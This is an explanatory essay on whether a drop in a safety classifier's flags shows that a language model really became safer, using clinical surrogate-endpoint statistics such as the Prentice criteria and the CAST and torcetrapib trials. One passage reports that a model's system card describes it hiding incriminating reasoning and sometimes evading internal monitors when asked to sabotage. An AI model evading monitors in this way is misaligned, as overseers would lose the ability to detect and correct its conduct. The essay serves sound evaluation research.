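# When a Change in a Safety Classifier's Score Shows a Change in Model Behavior

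## The question, and the terms it needs

A safety classifier is a trained program that takes a language model's response and returns a number for how unsafe the response looks. Researchers use such classifiers to judge whether a change to a model has made it safer, because a thorough test produces far more responses than people can read. In a typical case, a team fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on a chosen set of texts, hoping to get fewer harmful responses. The team gives the old and new versions the same 1,000 prompts and runs a toxicity classifier on the responses. The classifier flags 210 responses from the old version and 140 from the new one. Because the flagged share has fallen by a third, the team reports that the new version is safer.

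The team measured a classifier's output and reported a fact about the model's behavior. Researchers and companies routinely make this inference. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), a paper on removing toxicity from language models, reports a 3.9- to 8.3-fold drop in the probability of toxic output as its evidence of success after fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra states that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. Part of its evidence is that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

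Medical researchers faced this problem first. Trials of heart drugs often measure blood pressure or cholesterol instead of waiting years for heart attacks, and statisticians have worked out, partly from serious mistakes, when a change in such a measure is good evidence about patients' health. Much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

### What a classifier's score means

Safety classifiers come in three common forms. One is the text classifier, a neural network that reads a passage and outputs a number, usually between 0 and 1. The best-known text classifier for toxicity is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 61 papers that used the service to evaluate language models. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last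 day.

An AI judge is a general-purpose language model given written instructions for grading. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), for instance, a judge grades each of a medical model's answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and grades of 1 and 2 count as safe.

A probe scores a model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text, rather than the text of the response. The score is often just a weighted sum of the activations, so a probe takes little compute to run. A probe is also tied to one model, because fine-tuning alters the activations and the probe's input can therefore change even where the model's words stay the same.

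Text classifiers and probes get their definition of "unsafe" from labels. People or another model label examples as harmful or harmless, and training adjusts the classifier's parameters to make its outputs fit those labels. A judge gets its definition mainly from its instructions, though developers can train it on labels too. A classifier that fits one definition can do badly against another. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested five safety classifiers on a new set of labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful cases caught. The five scored 0.11 to 0.60 before training on the new labels and 0.65 to 0.81 after.

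Perspective's definition of toxicity came from online comment threads. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave the conversation. Politely written instructions for making poison would not count as toxic under this definition.

The chance that a text with a given score is toxic depends on how common toxic texts are. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalized its scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. If a score of 0.8 meant exactly an 80% chance of toxicity in that dataset, it would mean a chance of about 4% where only one comment in a hundred is toxic, because the odds of 4 to 1 have to be multiplied by starting odds of 1 to 99. Researchers usually count every text that scores above a chosen threshold as flagged. Studies with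 Perspective have often used 0.7, while *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), a paper on safer fine-tuning, counts the prompts for which a model's highest harm probability passes 0.4. A "share flagged" therefore depends on the threshold as well as on the classifier and the model.

### Intervention, score and target

In a randomized trial, investigators assign patients at random to receive a treatment or not. The two groups are then alike on average in everything else, so the difference between their average results estimates the treatment's average effect. A trial's endpoint is the result it is designed to analyze. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) defines a surrogate endpoint as one that stands in for measuring patients' well-being, daily functioning or survival directly. Investigators expect a surrogate endpoint to predict the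 treatment's benefit, but it does not measure that benefit itself.

The comparison is easier with language models because both versions can answer the same prompts. On a live service, no conversation happens twice, so companies run an A/B test, in which they randomly assign users to versions.

Three letters are enough to state the problem. A is the intervention, a deliberate change to the model such as fine-tuning, data filtering, editing or steering; A = 1 stands for the version with the change and A = 0 for the version without it. S is the classifier score, with higher values for responses that look less safe; it may also be a simple flag, 1 or 0. Y is the target, the property of behavior that the team wants to change, here whether a response is harmful. The two average effects are

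ΔS = mean(S | A = 1) − mean(S | A = 0)

ΔY = mean(Y | A = 1) − mean(Y | A = 0)

where the upright bar means "among responses with". In the team's case ΔS is 0.14 − 0.21 = −0.07, and nobody has measured ΔY. The classifier score becomes a surrogate at the moment when someone uses ΔS to draw a conclusion about ΔY. A careful comparison on the same prompts shows, up to sampling noise, that the intervention caused ΔS. It cannot by itself show what happened to Y.

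Unlike blood pressure, which lies on a causal path to the stroke that a trial hopes to prevent, a classifier score is not on a causal path to the outcome it stands in for. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, treat the judge's score and the costly label as parallel measurements of one response. The intervention changes the response, and the response determines both measurements. The response already exists and someone can examine it, which gives AI researchers an advantage over trial investigators, who may have to wait ten years for Y.

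A trusted label is an expensive judgment, made by careful human raters or a stronger model, that researchers treat as Y when they check the classifier. The label can still be wrong, and even experts disagree about it. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists rated responses to users in distress and agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Landesberg and Narayan used a version of GPT-5 as their source of trusted labels.

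Two rates, measured against trusted labels, describe a classifier's errors. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful responses that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags. Both rates depend on the responses being classified as well as on the classifier. A classifier has stable error rates if both rates are the same for A = 0 and A = 1.

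### Four claims that a change in the score might support

"The new model is safer" can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

The team's weakest possible claim is that the target changed at all, and even that can be wrong. Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored the same prompts, the RealToxicityPrompts collection, with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. A team that scored its old model in one year and its new model in the next could have reported a large improvement caused only by the update to Perspective.

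A steady score does not prove that behavior is unchanged either. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a Llama model complied with more harmful requests the longer it was fine-tuned, while the mean Perspective toxicity of its compliant answers changed less. The researchers conclude that non-refusal and toxicity are distinct concepts. They scored toxicity only in answers where the model had not refused, so the mean could not reflect the increase in such answers.

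A claim about direction is stronger, for example that harmful responses became rarer rather than more frequent. Direction often matters most when deciding whether to adopt the new version, but a small difference in the classifier's error rates between the two versions can reverse the apparent direction. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the example of a judge that recognizes 90% of good outputs and 95% of bad ones. If the judge recognizes three percentage points fewer of the good outputs from the changed system, a true improvement of 2.0 points appears as a decline of 0.25 points. Running more prompts makes this estimate more precise but does not correct the error.

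Another question is how large the change in behavior is. OpenAI published three figures on how much its updated GPT-5 model reduced undesired responses in conversations involving severe mental health symptoms. In an automated evaluation, the model was 92% compliant with the desired behavior, against 27% for the previous GPT-5, which is an 89% fall in undesired responses. OpenAI estimated a 65% fall in actual traffic. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses than from the older GPT-4o. The baselines and conversations differ, so the gaps between the figures do not measure the automated grader's error. All three figures show improvement, which is decent evidence that the model became safer, but none of them shows how much safer it became in the settings the other two cover.

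The last claim concerns the new version's level, for example that 14% of its responses are harmful. An error that adds the same amount to both versions' flagged shares cancels in the difference but remains in each level. The choice of prompts also affects the level. OpenAI selected its test conversations for their difficulty and warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Landesberg and Narayan require a separate check before any claim about levels. They learned a conversion from judge scores to trusted labels on one model version. It held for several others but overrated a deliberately unhelpful one, and they would report no level for such a version.

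### Predicting a case and predicting an effect

People usually defend a classifier by citing its accuracy, the share of labelled test responses it classifies correctly. On 1,000 labelled responses from the old version, the team's classifier flagged 190 of the 200 harmful ones and 20 of the 800 harmless ones, which makes it 97% accurate. Suppose fine-tuning then taught the model to drop its insults and give the same harmful content in polite language.

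| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses per 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful responses flagged | 190 | 120 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 20 | 20 |
| All flags | 210 | 140 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 90% |

The flags fall by a third, but the number of harmful responses stays the same. The fall in flags reflects a drop in the classifier's true-positive rate from 95% to 60%. If the new version instead produced 240 harmful responses and the true-positive rate were 50%, the classifier would raise 139 flags, and the team would report nearly the same success even though the model had become more harmful.

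High accuracy does not prevent a distorted ΔS here, because accuracy describes verdicts on one collection of responses, while an effect is a difference between two. The 97% was measured only on the old version's responses. A test set drawn from both versions would not have helped much, because the classifier is still 93.5% accurate over all 2,000 responses. The difference between its errors on the two versions distorts ΔS, and a pooled accuracy figure does not show that difference.

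Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found the pattern in real data. Crayton asked six models about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, varied the wording of the prompts, and used an automatic scorer to mark unsupported claims. The comparison is between prompts rather than models, but it has the same form. In a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer's F1 was 0.916, which most researchers would accept, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one kind of prompt to 33.3% under another. On 300 matched cases, a follow-up expressing certainty seemed to raise unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points over a neutral one. When a separate reference model labelled the same cases, the rise was 2.3 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Two other comparisons kept their direction. With only 48 responses for each kind of prompt,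 the spread in false-positive rates could be partly due to chance, and no human labelled the responses. The evidence is stronger for the 7-point overstatement on matched cases, which has a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 12.8, though it also takes the reference model's labels as the standard.

Medical statisticians have separate names for the two kinds of prediction. Individual-level association is how well the surrogate predicts the outcome for one patient. Trial-level association is how well treatment effects on the surrogate predict treatment effects on the outcome. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) want evidence of both. They criticize a protocol that justified pulse wave velocity, a measure of arterial stiffness, as a surrogate by its correlation with heart disease and death. They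 prefer a protocol that used a meta-analysis of randomized trials to link effects on blood pressure with effects on cardiovascular events and deaths.

Even a perfect individual-level association between a surrogate and an outcome does not guarantee that a treatment moves both in the same direction. Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, imagine a trial in which the surrogate predicts the outcome perfectly within the treated group and within the control group, but the line relating the two differs between groups. The treatment can then lower the surrogate and raise the harm. The central Prentice criterion, that the outcome is independent of treatment once the surrogate is known, rules this out because it requires the two lines to coincide.

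Most agreement figures reported for AI judges are individual-level. In the medical fine-tuning study, the judge's verdicts matched those of clinicians on 88.8% of a sample, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures are respectable evidence about the judge's verdicts on single answers, but they don't show whether it errs equally often before and after fine-tuning.

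The same doubt applies to the halved flag count for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor: it is less likely to put incriminating information into its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. If the flags depend partly on that reasoning, a lower true-positive rate would reduce the count even if the model's conduct stayed the same. Some of the improvement is probably real, because most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which the model was instructed to evade, and OpenAI's other alignment evaluations also found fewer violations. But we can't determine how much is real from the flag count alone.

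## The Prentice criteria and what they demand

Definitions current in the late 1980s treated a surrogate as a measure that correlates well enough with the true endpoint to take its place. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter use of the word. For him, S is a surrogate for Y only if a test of whether the treatment affects S is also a valid test of whether it affects Y. Such a test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the treatment makes no difference, and checks whether the data contradict it. In symbols, the definition is

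P(S | A) = P(S) if and only if P(Y | A) = P(Y)

where P(S | A) is the distribution of S under a given treatment and P(S) is its distribution over all patients together. The definition links the existence of the two effects and leaves their sizes open. Prentice considered asking for quantitative information too, but thought a qualitative link would be much easier to apply.

A single trial cannot show whether a measure meets this definition, because it yields only one pair of results. Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, point out that a direct check would take a large number of trials, each with a test on both endpoints. The Prentice criteria are conditions that researchers can examine in one trial:

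1. The treatment affects the surrogate: P(S | A) ≠ P(S).
2. The treatment affects the outcome: P(Y | A) ≠ P(Y).
3. The surrogate predicts the outcome: P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y).
4. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the outcome does not depend on the treatment: P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S).

Only the last two of the four criteria are Prentice's own operational criteria. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) lists all four. Most of the difficulty, and nearly all of the later argument, concerns the fourth.

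### From the fourth criterion to the definition

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, give the derivation for an outcome that either happens (Y = 1) or does not. It begins with an identity that holds for any data. The risk under treatment a is the average of the risks at each value of S, weighted by how common that value is under a:

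P(Y = 1 | A = a) = Σ P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) × P(S = s | A = a)

where Σ means a sum over all values s. By the fourth criterion, the risk at a given s is the same under either treatment, so a drops out of the first factor:

P(Y = 1 | A = a) = Σ P(Y = 1 | S = s) × P(S = s | A = a)

Now suppose the treatment has no effect on S. Then a drops out of the second factor as well, and the sum becomes P(Y = 1) for every treatment, so the treatment has no effect on Y either. Therefore, if S meets the fourth criterion, any treatment that changes Y must also change S.

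The definition also runs in the opposite direction: an effect on S has to imply an effect on Y. This is easy to secure when S takes only the values 0 and 1. Subtracting the last formula for A = 0 from the same formula for A = 1 gives

ΔY = [P(Y = 1 | S = 1) − P(Y = 1 | S = 0)] × ΔS

The bracketed term is not zero because S predicts Y, so ΔY is zero exactly when ΔS is zero. In the binary case, the formula also gives the direction and size of ΔY, which is more than Prentice asked for.

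An invented trial with 1,000 patients in each group illustrates the formula. S is high blood pressure after one year, and Y is a stroke within ten years.

| Strokes / patients | Placebo | Drug 1 | Drug 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 100 / 500 (20%) | 50 / 250 (20%) | 60 / 250 (24%) |
| Normal blood pressure | 20 / 500 (4%) | 30 / 750 (4%) | 45 / 750 (6%) |
| All | 120 / 1,000 | 80 / 1,000 | 105 / 1,000 |

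Drug 1 meets all four criteria. It lowers the share of patients with high blood pressure by 0.25, and the formula gives 0.16 × (−0.25) = −0.04, which matches the 40 strokes the drug prevents. Drug 2 lowers blood pressure just as much and also reduces strokes, so it meets the first three criteria. It fails the fourth because its patients have more strokes than placebo patients at either level of blood pressure. The formula again predicts 40 fewer strokes, but Drug 2 prevents only 15, a difference investigators could not detect by measuring only blood pressure.

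When S has three or more values, a treatment's effects on S can cancel out, leaving the average risk of Y unchanged. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed an example in which patients with a low, middle or high S have a 20%, 50% or 80% risk of the bad outcome, regardless of treatment. The control group has 50 patients with a low S, 300 with a middle S and 150 with a high S, while the treated group has 150, 100 and 250. The treatment has clearly changed S, but 280 of the 500 patients in each group have the bad outcome. Prentice ruled out such cases by also requiring that the change in S alter the average risk of Y. He thought this restriction was usually harmless but said that investigators have to justify it from what they know about how Y depends on S.

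Turning a finely graded measure into a yes-or-no one removes the problem of cancelling changes, but the new measure can fail the fourth criterion. Prentice discusses cancer trials in which S records only whether a tumour has disappeared completely. If one treatment more often shrinks tumours without eliminating them, its patients with S = 0 may live longer than patients with S = 0 on the other treatment. Replacing a classifier's score with a flag can cause the same problem, because two versions of a model can differ in how harmful their unflagged responses are.

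Prentice's longest example shows how hard his criteria are to meet. He asked whether a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer could stand in for death from breast cancer in trials of mammographic screening. Among women without the diagnosis, the death rate must be the same with and without screening, so the "advanced" category has to be broad enough that cancers outside it are almost never fatal. The same must hold among women with the diagnosis, so the category also has to be narrow enough that everyone in it faces similar prospects. Broadening the category makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder.

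### Objections and replies

To check the fourth criterion, investigators need both S and Y from patients on both treatments, so they still have to wait for Y, which a surrogate was supposed to let them avoid. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) face this difficulty in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, where the surrogates are AI predictions of heart failure from electrocardiograms. They need a version of the fourth criterion to use these predictions, and they class it as untestable where nobody has observed outcomes in treated patients. Researchers then have to argue from the treatment's mechanism that its effect would show up in the electrocardiogram. The usual reply is that one expensive trial that measures Y can justify using the surrogate in many cheaper ones. Prentice suggested that if advanced breast cancer proved a good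 surrogate for comparing standard mammography with no screening, it might also serve for a range of other mammography programmes.

That reply works only as far as the new treatment resembles the old one. Prentice deliberately defined a surrogate relative to the treatments being compared. He wrote that blood pressure may be a surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking records may be a surrogate for lung cancer when comparing educational programmes, but they are no use for comparing drugs meant to prevent the disease. Freedman and colleagues allow a surrogate to carry over to other treatments that act through the same pathway, but whether a treatment does so is a biological judgment that the original trial cannot settle. This dependence on treatment limits a surrogate's use, and leaving treatments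 out of the definition would only hide that limit.

A more technical objection is that the fourth criterion describes an association, which an unmeasured common cause of S and Y can distort. Suppose that half the patients in a trial are frail. On placebo, frail patients have high blood pressure and a 20% risk of stroke, while robust patients have normal blood pressure and a 2% risk. A drug's only effect is to bring everyone's blood pressure to normal, which cuts the frail patients' risk to 10% and the overall risk from 11% to 6%. Yet among patients with normal blood pressure, the risk is 2% on placebo and 6% on the drug, because the placebo patients in this group are all robust and half of the drug patients are frail. The fourth criterion fails even though the drug affects stroke risk only through blood pressure.

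Randomization does not prevent this. It balances the two whole groups, but S arises after treatment, and conditioning on such a variable distorts the interpretation of the treatment effect, according to *Incorporating baseline covariates to validate surrogate endpoints with a constant biomarker* (2021). *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) gives three conditions that together guarantee the fourth criterion: the treatment has no direct effect on Y, the treatment and Y have no unmeasured common cause, and S and Y have no unmeasured common cause. Random assignment ensures only the second. The distortion can also hide a direct effect, so data that satisfy the criterion do not prove that the treatment works through S.

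Still, the derivation above uses only proportions, so its conclusion holds for any population in which the fourth criterion is true, whatever the causes. Common causes become a problem when someone infers the criterion from a proposed mechanism or assumes it also holds for a new treatment. Statisticians later defined principal and strong surrogates in terms of causal effects instead.

The best-known objection to the criteria is that the fourth is hard to prove. The other three require investigators to find a relationship, which they can do with ordinary significance tests. The fourth requires them to show that a relationship is absent, and a nonsignificant result may only mean that the trial had too few patients. Researchers have often ignored this distinction. A multiple sclerosis study, *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*,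 states the fourth criterion as a treatment effect that becomes statistically insignificant after adjustment for the surrogate, which makes it easier for a small trial to meet than a large one.

Buyse and Molenberghs give an example of how little such a pass can mean. In a trial with 190 patients who were losing their sight to macular degeneration, 54% of patients on interferon lost at least three lines on a vision chart within a year, against 38% on placebo. The candidate surrogate was a loss of at least two lines at six months. Interferon multiplied the odds of the one-year loss by 1.93. After adjustment for the surrogate, the effect fell to 1.44 and was no longer significant (p = 0.34). But a 95% interval consistent with that p-value runs from about 0.7 to 3, so the data fit both a perfect surrogate and one that misses a large part of the harm.

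### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman and colleagues responded to the problem of proof by estimating how much of the treatment effect the surrogate accounts for. They fit two regression models for Y, one with the treatment alone and one with the treatment and S, and compute

proportion explained = 1 − (adjusted effect / unadjusted effect)

If S captures the whole treatment effect, the effect adjusted for S is zero and the proportion of the effect explained by S is 1. The proposed criterion is a confidence interval for this proportion whose lower end is above, say, 0.5 or 0.75, rather than an adjusted effect that is "not significant".

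They tried the method on a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men followed for an average of 7.4 years. Coronary events occurred in 8.8% of the placebo group and 6.9% of the treated group. The treatment effect on the log-odds scale was −0.261, and adjusting for cholesterol at one year shrank it to −0.131. Cholesterol thus explained 50% of the effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 591%. Even a perfect surrogate might not have reached 100%, because a man's cholesterol varies between measurements, and adjusting for a single noisy reading removes only part of the effect that runs through cholesterol.

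Freedman and colleagues calculated that a useful estimate needs a treatment effect at least four times its standard error. In the cholestyramine trial, the effect was about twice its standard error. At four standard errors and under favourable assumptions, a trial of a perfect surrogate has a 92% chance of showing that S explains more than half of the effect, but only a 25% chance of showing that it explains more than three quarters. Buyse and Molenberghs add that investigators with such strong evidence about Y hardly need a surrogate.

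More seriously, the quantity is not a proportion. Drug 2 in the table prevents 40 strokes by lowering blood pressure and causes 25 in another way, for a net benefit of 15. Blood pressure then "explains" 40/15, or 267%, of the effect. If a drug caused 10 strokes by raising blood pressure and prevented 30 in another way, blood pressure would explain −50% of its benefit. The quantity stays between 0 and 1 only when the effect through S and the remaining effect are in the same direction.

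Molenberghs and colleagues show that, for normally distributed S and Y, the proportion explained equals λ × ρ × ΔS/ΔY, where ρ is the correlation between S and Y within treatment groups and λ is the standard deviation of Y divided by that of S. This product can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Even if S predicts Y without error within each group and the two effects are equal, the result is λ, which can be any positive number. *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, 2022) lists estimates from real trials of 1.34 for ovarian cancer and −0.94 for schizophrenia. The schizophrenia study found almost no treatment effect, so its estimate comes from dividing by a number close to zero and is mostly noise.

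In 1989, Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how many measures would qualify. Alonso, Molenberghs and colleagues (2004), in *Prentice's Approach and the Meta-Analytic Paradigm*, quote his later explanation that he had proposed the framework to stress how special the circumstances must be, not to encourage its adoption. A recent guideline, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. That seems fair. The fourth criterion is nearly useless as a pass-or-fail test in a trial of ordinary size, but it states exactly what someone assumes when they infer an effect on Y from an effect on S.

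### The criteria for one classifier and one intervention

For the team whose flags fell from 210 to 140 per 1,000 responses, the first criterion requires that fine-tuning changed the share of flagged responses. It did, because the difference is about four standard errors even if we treat the two sets of responses as independent samples.

The second criterion requires that fine-tuning changed the share of responses that are harmful according to trusted labels. It is not met if the model only became polite, because both versions then give 200 harmful responses.

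The third criterion requires that flagged responses be harmful more often than unflagged ones. On the old version, 190 of 210 flagged responses were harmful (90%), compared with 10 of 790 unflagged ones (1.3%). A published accuracy figure supports only this criterion.

The fourth criterion means that a flagged response is equally likely to be harmful whichever version wrote it, and so is an unflagged one. The score must therefore capture every difference between the versions that matters for harm. Politeness is one such difference, and the score misses it. On the new version, 120 of 140 flagged responses are harmful (86%), close to the old figure, but so are 80 of 860 unflagged ones (9.3%). A team whose reviewers read only flagged responses would probably notice no change. If they labelled 300 unflagged responses from each version, they would expect to find about 4 harmful ones from the old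 version and 28 from the new. Even a classifier with stable error rates generally fails this criterion when harm becomes rarer, because a smaller share of its flags is then correct.

Landesberg and Narayan require a weaker condition. Their conversion from judge scores to trusted labels can also use features such as response length, and its errors need only average to zero on the new version's responses. The polite model fails this condition too. Applying the old version's rates of 90% and 1.3% to the flags on its responses predicts about 138 harmful responses per 1,000, but trusted labels would show 200, a mean residual of 0.062.

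## Clinical surrogates that failed, some that held, and how regulators grade them

Medicine has real examples of the problem illustrated by the invented polite model. Several drugs improved a surrogate as intended but left patients no better off, or killed some of them. Investigators discovered this only because they also counted deaths, heart attacks and fractures.

### Three drugs that improved the surrogate

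After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Patients with many such beats are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppress the beats, so cardiologists expected these drugs to prevent sudden deaths. The plan for the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) reflected that confidence. It had a formal boundary for stopping early if the drugs helped, but only an advisory one for stopping if they did harm (DeMets, *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, lecture slides).

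Every patient in CAST first tried the drugs without blinding, and investigators randomized only those whose irregular beats fell by 80 to 90%, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial*. The trial therefore studied people in whom the surrogate had already responded, 1,498 of whom were assigned to encainide, flecainide or a matching placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), or one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

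Arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 on the drugs and 5 on placebo, mostly through shock after a new heart attack. Nonfatal heart attacks, heart failure and rhythm disturbances were equally common in both groups, so counting nonfatal events would not have revealed the danger. The investigators did not find the mechanism. Suppressing extra beats would be useless if they are only a sign of a damaged heart, but that alone would not raise the death rate, so the drugs must also have done harm in some other way.

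Torcetrapib raises HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. People with low HDL have more heart attacks, and according to NEJM Journal Watch, this holds even for patients whose LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, is already low on a statin. In theory, raising HDL should therefore prevent heart attacks. In the ILLUMINATE trial, 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk received atorvastatin, a statin, and half of them also received torcetrapib.

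After a year on torcetrapib, patients' HDL had risen by 72.1% and their LDL had fallen by 24.9%. But the rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher than on atorvastatin alone (95% confidence interval 9% to 44%), and the death rate was 58% higher (14% to 119%). The investigators ended the trial early. Relying on LDL would have misled them too, although it has a much better record as a surrogate than HDL. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) uses LDL as its example of a surrogate that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts as validated.

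Torcetrapib seems to have failed for at least two reasons. First, Rader's editorial on ILLUMINATE recounts that imaging trials had shown no slowing of plaque build-up in the arteries, so the extra HDL did not give the expected protection. Second, the drug raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain sodium and lose potassium. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients with larger increases in blood pressure had lower mortality, which suggests that blood pressure did not cause the extra deaths. Deaths were more common among treated patients whose potassium had fallen further, which fits an effect of aldosterone. Both comparisons group patients by how they responded to the drug, so neither is randomized, and the investigators could not rule out harm from blocking CETP itself.

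Sodium fluoride had raised similar hopes for osteoporosis, the bone loss that makes older people prone to fractures. Fractures become more common as bone density falls, and fluoride was known to increase density, especially in the spine. In a four-year trial, 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis received calcium with either fluoride or a placebo. Fluoride raised median bone density by 35% in the lower spine and 12% in the neck of the thigh bone, but lowered it by 4% in the shaft of the radius, a forearm bone made mostly of hard outer tissue.

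The women on fluoride had 163 new vertebral fractures, against 136 on placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. They also had 72 fractures elsewhere, against 24 on placebo, and that threefold difference is hard to dismiss even though only 135 women completed the trial. *Fluoride and Bone* (Lindsay, 1990) points out that most of the fractures outside the spine were incomplete, though the risk of complete ones was also twice as high on fluoride. A later review, *Fluoride for treating postmenopausal osteoporosis* (Haguenauer, Shea and colleagues, 2000), also concluded that fluoride increases spinal density without reducing vertebral fractures, and that higher doses raise the risk of other fractures.

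Fluoride enters the mineral crystals of bone and changes their structure. *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, a case study from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, explains that the resulting bone is denser but more brittle. Density had predicted strength in ordinary bone, but the treatment produced a different kind of bone.

### How the link between surrogate and outcome breaks

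Fleming and DeMets classified the causes of such failures in 1996, and DeMets reproduces their diagrams in his slides. A surrogate is most likely to work when the disease causes the outcome only through the surrogate and the treatment acts only on that path. The diagrams show four ways the actual causal paths can differ from this ideal case.

The surrogate may not be on the causal path to the outcome. If the disease causes both separately, changing the surrogate doesn't help the patient. Extra heartbeats may be such a by-product. A safety classifier has the same weakness if it detects swearing, which often accompanies harmful content. Fine-tuning that removes only the swearing would then change the score but leave the harmful content.

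A disease can also cause the outcome in several ways, while the treatment blocks only the one that involves the surrogate. The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab may be an example. It clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains, but several large trials had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline, according to Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025). Other processes may keep the decline going, or amyloid may not contribute to it at all. Similarly, fine-tuning a language model could remove insults, which the classifier detects, but leave dangerous instructions, which it misses.

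Some treatments work in ways that the surrogate does not measure. A trial in 1,441 people with diabetes compared tight control of blood sugar with ordinary control over an average of six years. Early counts of tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the retina suggested that tight control was doing harm. Longer follow-up showed that it clearly reduced visual impairment, so doctors who relied on the early counts might have rejected a useful treatment. Similarly, a toxicity score may stay the same when a model's instructions for making a poison become too vague to use.

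Finally, a treatment can have effects unrelated to the disease process. Merck's osteoporosis drug odanacatib met its efficacy goals in a programme of more than 16,000 women, but Merck abandoned it after an analysis showed an increased risk of stroke. Bone density was a good guide to fractures in this case, but it could not have revealed the stroke risk. Similarly, fine-tuning a model against toxic language could make its medical advice less accurate, and a toxicity classifier would not detect the change.

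Bone formed under fluoride can be weaker than ordinary bone of the same density, which directly violates the fourth Prentice criterion, so fluoride does not fit neatly into any of the four diagrams. Its closest counterpart is the polite model, whose unflagged responses were more often harmful than before.

Doctors cannot always tell beforehand which of the four causes applies. Each is a claim about a mechanism, and the mechanism of the deaths in CAST was still unknown after the trial ended. The diagrams are more useful for thinking of ways a surrogate could fail than for ruling those failures out.

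### Surrogates that held

Blood pressure has a much better record as a surrogate for stroke. Over decades of randomized trials, investigators lowered blood pressure with several classes of drugs and counted strokes. Diuretics make the kidneys excrete more salt and water, beta blockers slow the heart, and other drugs relax the blood vessels. These drugs have different side effects, so a hidden effect of any one class is unlikely to explain why all of them reduce strokes. The most plausible explanation is that they all lower blood pressure.

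Even so, a drug's effect on blood pressure only roughly predicts its effect on stroke. Drugs' effects on diastolic pressure explain only 58% of the variation in their effects on stroke, according to a figure the Institute for Progress cites.

HIV treatment allows a comparison of two surrogates for the same disease. The virus destroys CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, so early trials used CD4 counts to judge drugs. One trial compared the drugs ddI and ddC in 467 patients who could not tolerate the standard treatment. After two months, CD4 counts were significantly higher on ddI, by about 20 cells. Yet 100 patients on ddI died, against 88 on ddC. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but nothing in the CD4 counts suggested that ddC might be at least as good.

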